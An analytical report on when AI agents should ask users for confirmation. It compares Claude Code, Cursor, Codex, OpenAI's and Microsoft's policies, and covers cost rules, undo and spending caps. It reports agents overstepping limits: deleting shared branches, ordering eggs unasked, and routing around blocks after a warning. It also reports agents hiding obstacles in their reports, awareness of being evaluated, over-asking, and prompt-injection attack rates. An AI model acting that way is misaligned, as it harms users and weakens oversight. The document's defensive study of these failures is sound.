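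These conditions make advance approval more like a confirmation, because the user has to know roughly what will happen before her permission counts. But they depend on the classifier interpreting her words correctly. In Anthropic's tests, it missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's words as consent. For example, it took "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to force-push.

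The sample is small, and the classifier has since moved to a newer model, so the current error rate may be quite different. But the errors were about whether the user had consented, which a confirmation could settle by asking her. Anthropic says that auto mode is a big improvement on skipping all permissions but arguably worse for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It also found that users accept 93% of prompts, which suggests that few people review them that carefully.

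Anthropic seems to have decided that the worst deletions shouldn't depend on this judgment. In September, auto mode sent critical-path deletions to the classifier. By November, it asked the user to confirm them in the terminal, with the same countdown, and denied them outside the terminal. A separate launch variable can return the decision to the classifier. Anthropic restored this confirmation in auto mode during the same autumn that it made the confirmation removable in `bypassPermissions` mode.

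Some tools bypass the classifier and go straight to the user for confirmation. These include connectors that an organisation has marked and tools that their developers have marked as needing the user's interaction. As of 23 September, Anthropic listed them among the actions that no mode approves automatically, not even `bypassPermissions`. If the developer of a customer database marked its delete function this way, an ordinary allow rule would not remove the confirmation. The database would then arguably be better protected than the home folder is now.

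### Other coding agents

Cursor's File-Deletion Protection makes the agent ask before it deletes any file. This is much broader than Claude Code's list, but it is off by default. The most permissive mode in Cursor's *Run Modes*, "Run Everything", runs every tool call automatically, and Cursor recommends it to users who accept the risk and "want zero prompts". In another mode, Auto-review, a model reviews the agent's actions. If it blocks an action that the agent still judges reasonable, Cursor asks the user to confirm. Cursor warns that the reviewing model can make mistakes and isn't a security boundary.

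The optional protection may also be incomplete. In *Claude Code Assassin ==> Cursor Support Hides*, a July 2025 thread on Cursor's forum, a user cites another user's report that the agent could still delete a folder through a PowerShell command. If that report was right, the protection covered Cursor's own file tool but not the terminal. The user who cited it also couldn't reach the setting without first turning on automatic running, which he hadn't done.

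Snowflake's "Bypass Approvals" removes nearly every confirmation for deletions, so the agent could delete a folder or a table of customer records without asking. Snowflake also doesn't automatically approve "certain other destructive tools", but it doesn't name them. It advises users to keep approvals on for overnight tasks, and to run the task once while they are present and approve the tools it needs so that it doesn't stall later. For the remaining risks, Snowflake offers an optional sandbox for terminal commands.

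OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for what the agent can access (the sandbox) and when it asks for approval (the approval policy), which the other products tend to combine. Under the approval policy `never`, the agent doesn't stop for approval, but a user can still prevent deletions by choosing a read-only sandbox. The `danger-full-access` setting removes the sandbox. As of March 2026, a single flag with the alias `--yolo` turned off both protections, and OpenAI marked it "not recommended".

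Codex appears to have one approval rule that users can't switch off. OpenAI writes that Codex "always" requires approval to use a tool that a connected app labels as destructive. This seems to conflict with a policy under which Codex never asks for approval. Codex may refuse such calls under that policy, or the rule may apply only when approvals are on. Users who want to protect records in a connected app shouldn't rely on OpenAI's statement alone.

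Seqera AI, an assistant for scientific data pipelines, is the counterexample. Seqera's *Command approval* describes a "full" mode for experienced users that runs everything automatically except dangerous commands, which still require confirmation.

### Would a fixed confirmation have prevented known deletions?

Three reported deletions suggest that a confirmation as narrow as Claude Code's would rarely help. The first comes from Anthropic's internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it deleted branches from the shared copy of a project, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Anthropic doesn't say which permission mode was on. Claude Code's fixed confirmation wouldn't have appeared, because deleting a shared branch doesn't involve `rm` on a critical folder. A confirmation that named the branches might have prevented the deletion,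 and Anthropic now expects auto mode to block such a request as too vague.

In December 2025, IAmX (2025) reported a loss of files on Cursor's support forum in a post titled *Agent deletes critical files without confirmation*. Staff asked which automatic-running setting was active and whether the agent had used the terminal or deleted the files directly. Without those answers, we can't tell whether the user had waived a confirmation or the product had failed to show one. Requiring confirmation for every deletion would have helped only if the requirement covered the method the agent used.

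In *Agents deleting files outside workspace without confirmation*, a user of a March 2026 build of Cursor reported that agents had deleted files outside the project folder under the default settings, with File-Deletion Protection off. Cursor's staff confirmed a bug in which the program checked whether the agent could write outside the project but failed to check deletions. They later said they had fixed it. Turning on File-Deletion Protection would have produced a confirmation, but a rule like Claude Code's wouldn't have, because the agent used a file tool instead of a terminal command.

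Another forum user asked why anyone would expect a confirmation after telling the agent to delete a file. That's a reasonable objection to the quick test in the bug report, where the user had asked for the deletion, but it doesn't cover an agent that picks the wrong file or decides by itself that a file is in the way.

These reports suggest that which deletions Claude Code's confirmation covers matters at least as much as whether users can switch it off. None of them shows an agent in full-autonomy mode destroying a home folder. But they don't prove that the confirmation is useless, since a deletion it prevented would be unlikely to appear on a forum.

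### Why coding tools give way

The most obvious reason coding agents let users switch off approvals is that those users tend to have more expertise. Someone who sets an environment variable before starting a program probably understands what `rm -rf` does, while a browser extension has to be safe for people who have never opened a terminal. But expertise doesn't help much against prompt injection. Willison describes how Claude Code finished several side projects while he was busy with something else, then cites prompt injection in warning readers never to run it with permissions skipped.

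Unattended runs also explain some of the design. Developers often leave an agent working for hours, and a prompt that waits forever would stall the run until they return. The countdown already prevents this, so the opt-out is necessary only if a deletion has to happen while nobody is watching, or if false alarms keep blocking harmless commands.

The best justification for letting coding agents delete files without approval is that they can work in disposable environments. Developers can run an agent in a container, an isolated space on a computer that they can delete and rebuild, so they may lose only a few minutes if it erases its home folder. Browser agents have no equivalent, because there is no disposable copy of the user's inbox or bank account. This difference may also explain why Anthropic still promises a confirmation before permanent file deletions in Cowork, which works on people's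 actual documents.

Anthropic tells users to set the variable only in an isolated environment whose contents they don't mind losing, but it doesn't list isolation as a condition for the variable to work. The variable also works on an ordinary laptop with files that aren't backed up. Anthropic could probably require isolation, since Claude Code already checks for a recognised sandbox to determine whether it can run with administrator rights in this mode.

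An agent running in a container can still delete a shared branch or a company database if it has network access and the right passwords. In `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code has no built-in confirmation for `terraform destroy`. Anthropic recommends containers without internet access, which would prevent these deletions, but many coding tasks need a connection. The confirmation that Anthropic kept longest protects the local disk, which a container can already protect.

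## Which actions should keep a confirmation, and when would undo or a spending cap do instead?

Payments, messages and deletions don't all need the same protection, although OpenAI's guidance for developers treats them alike. Confirmations are most justified for permanent deletions without a backup, and for messages that reveal something private or commit the user to something. Small purchases need them least, because a refund or a spending cap can limit the loss.

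### OpenAI's three levels

As of 23 November 2026, OpenAI gave developers of computer-use agents three levels for risky actions:

- **Hand-off.** The user takes over for the last step of changing a password, and to get past safety barriers such as a browser's warning about an insecure site.
- **Confirmation at the moment of action.** Besides payments, messages and deletions, this level covers changing account permissions, installing newly downloaded software, changing system settings and medical-care actions.
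- **Advance approval can be enough.** Besides logins, uploads and moving files, this level covers passing an age check, accepting a site's own "are you sure?" warning, and entering sensitive data for a use the user has specifically approved.

The middle level ignores the size of the action, so a $3 app and a $3,000 flight get the same question. It also covers "deleting local or cloud data" without distinguishing moving data to the trash from deleting it permanently.

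OpenAI's more lenient treatment of uploads is debatable, since the user may be unable to recall a file once somebody has downloaded it. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research interface for supervising agents. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is "always", so the user must approve it. Clicking a button is "maybe", so a language model decides whether to ask. OpenAI may have been more lenient because a user who names the file and the site has already decided most of what matters, although OpenAI would still have the agent ask about a request as specific as "pay Anna $40 for dinner".

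OpenAI says the safest default is to let the agent do all the safe work it can and pause for confirmation when the next action "would create external risk". By then the agent knows the total, the recipient and the wording, so the user can check them. With sensitive data, the agent must ask before typing it into a form, because OpenAI counts typing it there as sending it.

If an agent asks late, it may work for twenty minutes before the user finds out that it misunderstood the request at the second step. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks during a task to minimise the total time spent on checking, correcting and redoing work. Compared with checking only at the end, these intermediate checks reduced task time by 13.54% on average, and 39 of 48 participants preferred them. They are meant to save time, while OpenAI's checks are meant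 to prevent harm, so a long task may need both. A developer who strictly follows OpenAI's advice not to ask early would leave out the time-saving checks.

The three levels are guidance for developers and do not bind users. OpenAI tells developers to enforce the rules in their own application, because instructions to the model don't replace that enforcement. Enforcing them is harder when the model writes scripts instead of clicking, as OpenAI recommended for GPT-6 Astra as of 27 November 2026. A single script could fill the basket and place the order, so a check that runs only between scripts would come too late. The developer has to build the check into the functions the script calls.

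OpenAI has also suggested wording that developers could copy to prevent users from waiving confirmations in their requests, if the model obeyed it. A sample prompt in *Using GPT-5.4*, a guide to an earlier model, lets the user override the agent's style and initiative but adds that "permission constraints do not yield".

### Microsoft lets the request settle it

Microsoft's researchers have changed their minds about whether an agent should complete risky steps. They trained their first small web agent, Fara-7B, never to go past a "critical point", which is a step at which an agent should stop and consult the user, such as the final step of a payment. In an example from *Fara-7B* (2025), the agent sets the cuisine, place, date and time for a restaurant booking but doesn't click "Reserve".

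Newer models can complete a task, including its irreversible step. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks by whether the user has authorised the irreversible step, given all the details of the task, and supplied the personal data it needs. If she has done all three, the agent submits the form without pausing. If only the authorisation is missing, the agent fills in everything and asks before submitting it.

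The hardest case is when a user authorises a step but leaves its details open, for example by saying "book me a flight" and giving the agent permission to submit the purchase. Microsoft's agent is supposed to ask for the missing details and then buy the ticket without another confirmation, so the user could approve the purchase before anyone knows the price. OpenAI's guidance would require a confirmation there. Users can therefore waive Microsoft's payment stop on request, but not OpenAI's.

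### Four criteria

The most common reason to require confirmation is that an action cannot be undone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, such as deleting files, sending emails and making purchases. However, it is difficult to decide which actions count as irreversible.

Researchers at Apple and the University of Washington ran workshops with 12 experts on the effects of actions in mobile apps (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, *From Interaction to Impact*, 2024). The researchers started with three categories: actions users can undo at once, actions that take several steps to undo, and actions users can't undo without outside help. The experts found this too simple. Some messaging apps let users retract a message, but only for two minutes. An order is easy to cancel before it ships and harder afterwards. Even a successfully reversed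 action may leave traces, such as a confirmation email.

When annotators then labelled recorded actions, the first two agreed on reversibility only 55.5% of the time. They agreed 95% of the time on overall impact, meaning whether the agent could act alone, should ask first or should leave the step to the user. So people may find it easier to agree on whether an agent should ask than on whether an action is reversible. But the 95% may be inflated if it includes the many browsing tasks where the agent obviously doesn't need to ask. The best language model in the study matched the human impact ratings 58% of the time, and it rated clearing an empty calculator history as a significant action. Today's models are probably better, but they still have to apply a category that people disagree about.

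*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives a stricter definition. An action is fully reversible only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the user or agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A sent message fails the last condition as soon as it arrives. The definition is clearer than most, but applying it still takes judgment. When Sufi, helped by an AI system, rated 148 software tools, he agreed with his and Waghmare's draft labels for only 75.

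Irreversibility also doesn't determine who bears the loss. Suppose the user shares the folder of old downloads with her sister, who keeps her tax documents there. The user can accept the risk of losing her own files, but she can't accept it on her sister's behalf. The experts in Zhang and colleagues' workshops added a separate category for effects on other people. Such an effect can't be enough by itself to justify a confirmation, since almost everything an agent does online affects someone, including a correct grocery order, which the shop has to fill.

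A third criterion is whether the agent speaks in the user's name. Suppose an agent tells a user's landlord that she will withhold rent until he fixes the tap. She has lost no money or data and can send a correction, but he has read the threat and may act on it. This criterion identifies harm that a price limit or a backup would not prevent. But it also covers trivial messages such as "Thanks, see you at six", so it would produce many unnecessary confirmation requests.

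The $3 app and the $3,000 flight differ in the size of the possible loss, but the agent often can't predict it. The old downloads might include the only copy of a signed lease, and the loss of family photos can't be measured in money. An agent that has misread the task is also likely to misjudge how much harm a mistake would do.

The first three criteria identify the kind of harm a mistake could do, and the fourth helps decide whether that harm justifies an interruption. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* adds two considerations about how likely a mistake is: the agent's confidence that it has understood the user, and whether the action is new in that context. Confidence is unreliable under prompt injection, because a hijacked agent may be confident that it is doing what the user wants.

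### Borderline cases

Placing an order needs a confirmation, but filling a basket normally doesn't, because the user can empty it again. Some shops have a button that buys an item immediately, bypassing the basket, so the agent has to recognise what a button does rather than rely on the usual sequence of pages. The agent may also need to stop earlier at a new shop. On a hotel site, for example, Fara-7B stops as soon as the form for personal details appears, well before any payment.

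If the agent saves a message as a draft in the user's own mailbox instead of sending it, she can read it before it goes out. Colleagues may read the draft before she does if it is in a shared mailbox or a document they have open. OpenAI's rule requires the agent to get permission before it even types her phone number into a website's contact form.

Moving a file to the trash is close to moving it to another folder, so advance approval should be enough. Emptying the trash should require a confirmation. Many services also empty the trash automatically after a few weeks, so files can be permanently deleted without the agent asking for that confirmation. The agent should at least report which files it has moved to the trash and when they will be deleted.

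If a user can cancel a hotel room without charge until the day before arrival, a mistaken booking may cost her almost nothing, provided she notices in time and the hotel gives the refund. For a simple booking like this, a prompt notice with the cancellation deadline could replace the confirmation. The confirmation should stay if the agent has to give up something else to make the booking. For example, if it cancels a cheaper room, the user may not get the old price back.

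An agent should ask before starting a free trial, and the question should state the renewal date and the later price. A rule based only on the current charge would let the agent sign up without asking, because the trial is free at first. But a trial that turns into a $15 monthly subscription costs $180 if the user doesn't notice for a year.

The user can delete a private calendar appointment without anyone else knowing. If the agent adds guests, the calendar may email them all, and deleting the event may email them again. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme puts content meant for outsiders in the most irreversible class, but doesn't count a notification that is only a side effect of another change. An invitation is meant for outsiders, so it belongs in that class. Moving an existing meeting is harder to classify, because the agent only edits a time but the guests may rearrange their day. It is better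 to ask for confirmation whenever an event has guests.

In all these cases the agent also has to identify which tap takes effect. In Dropbox, for example, tapping "Delete link" opens a dialog, while tapping "Share" after choosing a recipient shares the file immediately. An agent that waits for the app's own dialog would be safe when deleting the link but would share the file without confirmation. *MobileGrail* (2026), which describes a small safety model for phone agents and gives these examples, accepts a block one step early when it is unclear whether a tap will complete an unauthorised action. Confirmations could work the same way, with the agent asking before the tap whenever it can't tell whether another screen will follow.

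### When is a question worth the trouble?

A simple rule is to ask when p × d × L is greater than c:

- p is the chance that the user doesn't want the action.
- d is the chance that she catches the problem if the agent asks.
- L is the loss if the action goes ahead.
- c is the cost of asking.

The rule is a basic expected-value calculation that compares the average loss a question prevents with the trouble it causes. Zhou and colleagues credit the computer scientist Eric Horvitz with an early use of similar models to decide when software should step in. Their model extends the idea to tasks with many steps.

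Suppose there is a 1% chance that a grocery order is wrong, a 50% chance that the user would notice the error when asked to confirm, and $200 at stake. Asking is then worth 1% × 50% × $200 = $1. If answering takes her 18 seconds and she values her time at $20 an hour, it costs her 10 cents, so the agent should ask. If only $5 is at stake, asking is worth 2.5 cents, so the agent shouldn't ask. The break-even stake is $20. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows precisely how often a given agent makes mistakes or how often a given user would notice them.

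The answer can change even if the price stays the same. If the user approves most prompts without reading them and d falls to 5%, the benefit for the $200 order drops to 10 cents, which is no more than the cost. If she is in a meeting and misses the last delivery slot because the agent is waiting for her approval, c could be several dollars. A late delivery might bother her more than a small risk of a wrong order.

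An unwanted action is also more likely after the agent has read a stranger's email, and an attacker will choose an action that causes a large loss. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that takes into account what the agent has already done. Once the agent has read data, it must ask before any action that could send data outside, unless every destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded agent runs and looked at 29 attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. Under their rule, the agent would have asked before all 29 harmful actions, compared with 18 under a simpler rule that separates reading from writing. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the number of questions rose only from 1,895 to 1,904.

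This is encouraging, because a question that depends on context may catch much more without interrupting the user much more often. But the test replayed runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no users answered the questions. All 11 additional catches also came from treating a visit to a web page as a way for data to leak.

The cost rule shows when asking is worthwhile, but not why a user shouldn't be allowed to switch the question off. If she earns $200 an hour, or knows that the agent has placed the same order correctly fifty times, switching it off may be worthwhile by her own estimates. The company could dispute those estimates, but that would only justify warning her and keeping the confirmation on by default. Losses to other people are different, because she may leave them out of her estimates altogether.

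### Undo, delay and spending caps

The agent can skip the confirmation if another safeguard reduces the loss from a mistake to below the break-even point. Suppose the user has a 95% chance of noticing a bad $200 order and cancelling it in time, with effort worth a dollar. The expected loss from a bad order falls from $200 to about $11, and the benefit of asking falls to between 5 and 6 cents. If asking still costs 10 cents, cancellation would be a good enough substitute for the confirmation.

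An undo button helps only if the user notices the mistake and nothing important has happened since. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when an agent edits a file, somebody else adds to it, and the user then wants to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the old copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other person's work. A merge that compared the versions kept both people's work if the changes were in separate paragraphs. If the changes overlapped, it left the conflict for a person to resolve.

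Researchers have paid little attention to reversing what agents do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found that 27 of 435 works offered any kind of rollback. Even fewer offered a way to reverse a completed payment or deletion. The survey covers research more than products, and many shops and mail services have their own ways to cancel. But an agent's developer can't assume that the agent will be able to undo its actions.

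**Delayed sending.** A mail program can hold a message for ten minutes so that the user can stop it. This is less work for her than a confirmation, because she does nothing if she is happy with the message. But if she doesn't respond, the message goes out, whereas an unanswered confirmation normally leaves it unsent. A delay is therefore useless if she is away from her screen, unless another check runs in the meantime. *Cordon* (2026) proposes a system for agents that holds outgoing effects until the whole task has passed a check against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the applicable policy. After releasing them, the system can only compensate for them, not undo them. Holding messages back also does harm if they are urgent.

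A backup can make a permanent deletion reversible, but only if it is complete before the agent deletes anything. Waghmare and Sufi require the program to confirm that it has saved the earlier state, and to treat the action as irreversible if saving fails. The backup also has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, or a hijacked agent could delete both copies. In their replay, backups would have removed only one of the 1,904 questions in ordinary runs, because few of the actions were private file changes. Backups would probably remove more questions in coding or file management. They can't help with a leaked document, because restoring the original doesn't remove the copy someone else has.

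A refund returns money but doesn't necessarily undo a purchase. The user may have to pay for return shipping, wait for the money or argue with the seller. If the agent ordered the wrong medicine, the user may also go without the right one for several days. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether a later action can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. That authorisation comes from the organisation's policy, so it need not involve asking a user. The same sorting could still help a shopping agent distinguish an item with free returns from a non-refundable ticket.

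A spending cap limits the loss even if the user never notices the mistake. With the numbers above, asking for confirmation would be worth 25 cents under a $50 limit per order, so the confirmation should stay. Under a $15 limit, asking would be worth only 7.5 cents, and the agent could buy without it. But ten wrong orders at $15 still cost $150, so there also has to be a cap on total spending per day or month. A payment mandate can include limits like these.

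A spending cap should be part of the payment system, because a limit set only in the agent's instructions may fail when someone manipulates the agent. The cap also has to count charges that begin after a free trial, or the agent could start several trials without using any of the cap. OpenAI advises developers to set step, time or cost limits on each run, but such a cost limit may only restrict what the developer pays for the model. A cap also doesn't check whether the user wanted the purchase, so an agent following an injected instruction can still buy a $14 gift card.

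Money is the easiest of the three kinds of loss to limit in advance. Undoing a deletion requires a working backup, and a message can't be reliably recalled once someone has read it. Yet the browser and desktop agents compared earlier protect payments most and messages least. This may be because theft is an obvious danger and a wrong payment leads to a complaint about a specific sum. Another possible reason is that agents may send far more messages than they make purchases. If each confirmation takes 10 cents' worth of the user's time, confirming forty emails a day would take $4 worth, mostly on harmless messages.

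Developers could reduce this burden without giving up the confirmation for messages. The agent could ask before it writes to a new recipient, attaches a file or makes a commitment, and before it sends any message after reading content from a stranger. The user could then let it answer her regular contacts on its own. The email to the landlord would still need her approval if the agent had just read his last message, because that message might contain the hidden instruction.

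## Does the agent ask, and does the user read the question?

A confirmation prevents a mistake only if the agent asks and the user notices the problem. If an agent asks before 98% of the purchases that need a confirmation, and the user catches half of the bad purchases they are asked about, confirmations prevent 49% of the bad purchases. OpenAI publishes scores for how often its agents ask. It is harder to measure how often users notice a problem, because researchers have to know which requests the user should have refused.

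### Four ways to make an agent stop

The most flexible way to require confirmation is to train the model to ask for it, or to put the rule in its instructions. This can cover any action a company can describe in words, including "messages that commit the user to something". But the model has to recognise that it is about to take such an action, and it may not if it has misread the page or been misled by a prompt injection.

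Google's agent in Chrome relies on a fixed software check for some confirmations and on the model's judgment for others. 9to5Google's *Google explains Gemini in Chrome’s agentic browsing security, protections* quotes the company's description of both, given before the agent's launch. When the agent is about to open a banking or medical site, Chrome compares the address with a list of sensitive sites and requires the user's confirmation. For purchases, payments and messages, Google says only that the agent "will try to pause" and get permission first, or ask the user to complete the step.

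The difference makes sense because a program can compare an address with a list, but nobody has a list of every button that places an order. A button labelled "Continue" opens another page on one site and charges the card on another, so a model has to interpret the page. Fixed checks are therefore reliable, but only for the cases they cover. Google's list won't stop a wrong grocery order, and Claude Code's path check won't stop a script that deletes the same folder by other means.

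An agent may also try to get around a check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that starts just after a warning or an access error has blocked the model during office work. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried another way to complete the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI switched off the other safeguards for the test. Still, a check that covers only one way of taking an action protects the user less if the agent responds to it by trying another.

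Google adds a second model, the "User Alignment Critic", which reviews each action the agent plans and can veto it. 9to5Google reports that this model receives only a summary of the action and none of the untrusted page content, so hidden text on the page can't reach it directly. If it keeps rejecting the agent's plans, control returns to the user. The critic should catch an email unrelated to the task, but it may miss an order for ten cartons of milk instead of one, since the user did ask for milk.

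If the shop has saved the user's card and the agent can click the pay button, the hand-off depends on the model's training, as an ordinary confirmation does. A hand-off is much more reliable if the agent lacks something it needs to complete the step. For instance, Google's model has no direct access to the passwords saved in Chrome, and Chrome asks the user before using one to sign in to a site. A payment page that requires a security code the agent doesn't know would have the same effect.

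Bank authentication happens outside the agent, so a confused or hijacked model cannot skip it. It fails if the agent can answer for the cardholder, for example when the bank sends a code to a mailbox the agent has open. It also covers only the payments for which the bank requires it, which depends partly on payment law, and the bank's message normally shows the shop and the total but not the items or quantities. Ordinary mail programs have no comparable check on the "Send" button.

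### How often OpenAI's agents ask

OpenAI reported in January 2025 that Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it (its recall), based on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. If recall for purchases matched this average, Operator would have placed about one order in twelve without asking, but an average can hide categories with lower recall.

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest eggs he could have delivered. He only wanted to know the price, but Operator ordered a dozen through the delivery service Instacart for $31.43, including fees and a tip. It skipped the confirmation that should have let him catch the mistake, a failure OpenAI acknowledged. He could still have stopped the order if his bank had asked him to approve the charge.

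OpenAI had also run Operator without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. In the other five, the agent emailed the wrong recipient, twice removed labels from emails in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and included a wrong item in a food order. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

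That estimate looks optimistic, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure. If risk means the number of harmful mistakes, and the agent asks 92% of the time, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they are asked to confirm to reduce risk by 90%. If they caught half, the reduction would be 46%. A person who glances at "Shall I set the reminder?" could easily miss a wrong date.

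Bans that depend on training also fail sometimes. On a set of artificial examples, Operator refused 94% of the banking transactions and other high-stakes tasks it was supposed to refuse. OpenAI kept this arrangement when it moved Operator to a newer model, o3.

#### From one policy to several

OpenAI originally trained a single confirmation policy into the model. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a new approach, in which the model learns to follow OpenAI's written rules for high-risk actions and a written confirmation policy that developers can adjust. OpenAI can now fix a badly worded rule without retraining the model. It could also let users adjust the confirmation policy, for instance to make it stricter, but as of March 2026 it didn't offer this.

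A user can cancel a written policy by saying "don't check with me" unless the model ranks the policy above the user's request. OpenAI tests this ranking with attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions, and reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of them. These attempts cover all kinds of instructions, so the result may not apply exactly to confirmations.

The change of method hardly affected how often the models asked for confirmation. On a new version of the confirmation test, GPT-5.4 scored 1.00 for financial transactions, 1.00 for high-stakes communication and 0.94 for other confirmations, the same as GPT-5.2. OpenAI later reported scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.93 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The small drop may be noise, since OpenAI doesn't give the number of test cases. Because the test had changed, these scores don't show how much the models have improved on Operator's 92%.

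The scores are high, but an agent can only ask about a danger it has noticed. In a separate test, OpenAI planted user changes in the agent's working files and checked whether the agent would overwrite them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding this, well below its scores for payments and messages. An agent can usually recognise an order page, but saving a file looks the same to it whether or not the save erases someone else's work. It may therefore never ask for confirmation before an accidental deletion.

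#### Asking too often

A model could get a perfect score on a recall test by asking before every click, so OpenAI also needs to know how often its models ask unnecessarily. It lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the faults it looked for in GPT-5.4. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply, and used automatic labels to count the faults. It groups unnecessary confirmations with deceptive behaviours because its earlier research found both in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

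This is a useful check on ordinary conversations, but it doesn't measure how often an agent in a browser stops to ask before a harmless click. For a shopping agent, the two error rates should be reported together, because a user who is asked before every search as well as every payment will soon learn to click "Allow" without reading the question.

#### What a confirmation policy changes

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measured what the agents did, not whether they asked. Testers gave four models tasks in realistic workplace software, such as email, messaging and sales applications. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe solution. Each model did the tasks with and without the confirmation policy in its instructions. The table gives the rates of unwanted outcomes that OpenAI reports for two of the models.

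| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leaving without permission | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

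For the older model, the policy cut unauthorised payments by about four fifths but unauthorised messages by only a third. One likely reason is that a payment is easier to recognise than a message that goes beyond what the user wanted.

The policy made much less difference to Astra, which was already more careful. Even without it, Astra had fewer unauthorised transactions than Sol had with it. If later models continue this trend, the case for compulsory confirmations will depend more on rare severe mistakes and attacks, and less on the model's everyday carelessness. But 4.3% is still a high rate of unauthorised transactions, even in a test that OpenAI designed to be difficult.

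These rates may also make the models look better than they are, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. In a replay of coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.83% of runs, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's card for the next models, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of being aware of evaluation.

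The same card reports that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely to omit known obstacles when they described their work. This finding concerns reports, not confirmations, but users rely on the agent's honesty in both. A question such as "Shall I book the room?" is of little use if the agent has found that the booking is non-refundable and doesn't say so.

#### An agent told never to ask

OpenAI's dots, the always-on agents it launched on 29 September 2026, came closest to a test of confirmations that users cannot switch off. Dots read mail, handle recurring work and follow up on their own initiative, so they have many chances to act while nobody is watching. OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for them and gave it a higher priority than the confirmation policy in Codex.

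Human testers then tried to make dots leak data or exceed their instructions. In some scenarios, the user had told the agent never to ask permission and to work entirely on its own. The testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and sought confirmation. OpenAI reports that changes to the policy mitigated these weaknesses in the scenarios it tested, including those with the never-ask instruction, but it doesn't give a rate. It acknowledges that some vulnerabilities remain but considers them hard to exploit, because the attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either a very permissive request or advanced techniques.

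Dots also had trouble keeping the permissions for different tasks separate. OpenAI gave them a series of related tasks in which the limits often changed without the user saying so. Evaluators flagged moderate overreach, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. None of the cases was severe. An agent may therefore apply a user's advance approval to a different task later, which is a reason to ask again just before the action.

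### What happens under attack

A prompt injection can bypass a confirmation by getting the agent to do something harmful that doesn't require approval, or by convincing it that the user has already approved. Both become less likely as models get better at recognising injected instructions.

Anthropic published new results when it released Claude in Chrome to all paying users in August 2026. None of the attacks in its original test set still succeeded against its newest models, so it switched to stronger attacks from professional testers. Without additional safeguards, these attacks succeeded in 17.6% of the cases in which Claude Opus 4.5 saw them and 3.8% of the cases in which Claude Opus 5 did.

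The safeguards have improved even more than the models. One safeguard is a set of probes that scan pages and emails and warn Claude about suspected injections. The November 2025 probes barely helped Opus 4.5 against this test set, and attacks still succeeded 16.7% of the time. Anthropic reports that with the current probes and the classifier that reviews each action, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. It checked the successful attacks by hand and rated them all low in severity.

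The zero doesn't apply to users who have chosen "Skip all approvals", because the classifier doesn't run in that mode. For Opus 5, the 3.8% is a better guide, though the rate would be lower if the probes still help. A fixed confirmation matters most for these users, and they have the weakest defence against attacks meant to persuade the model to skip it.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product and chose both the attacks and the criteria for success. The results may still be right, and a company has good reason to look for weaknesses before attackers do. But Anthropic itself points out that attackers will adapt to the safeguards.

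Gray Swan, an outside company that specialises in attacking AI systems, tried 1,810 selected attacks on GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, including attempts to make the agent destroy data or send money without authorisation. OpenAI reports an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's internal test, by contrast, Astra resisted 99.79% of injections.

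The two results are closer than they look, because even a small chance of success grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt independently succeeded 0.6% of the time, an attacker with 15 attempts would have about an 8.6% chance of getting through at least once. Someone who hides instructions on a popular web page gets a new attempt with every agent that visits.

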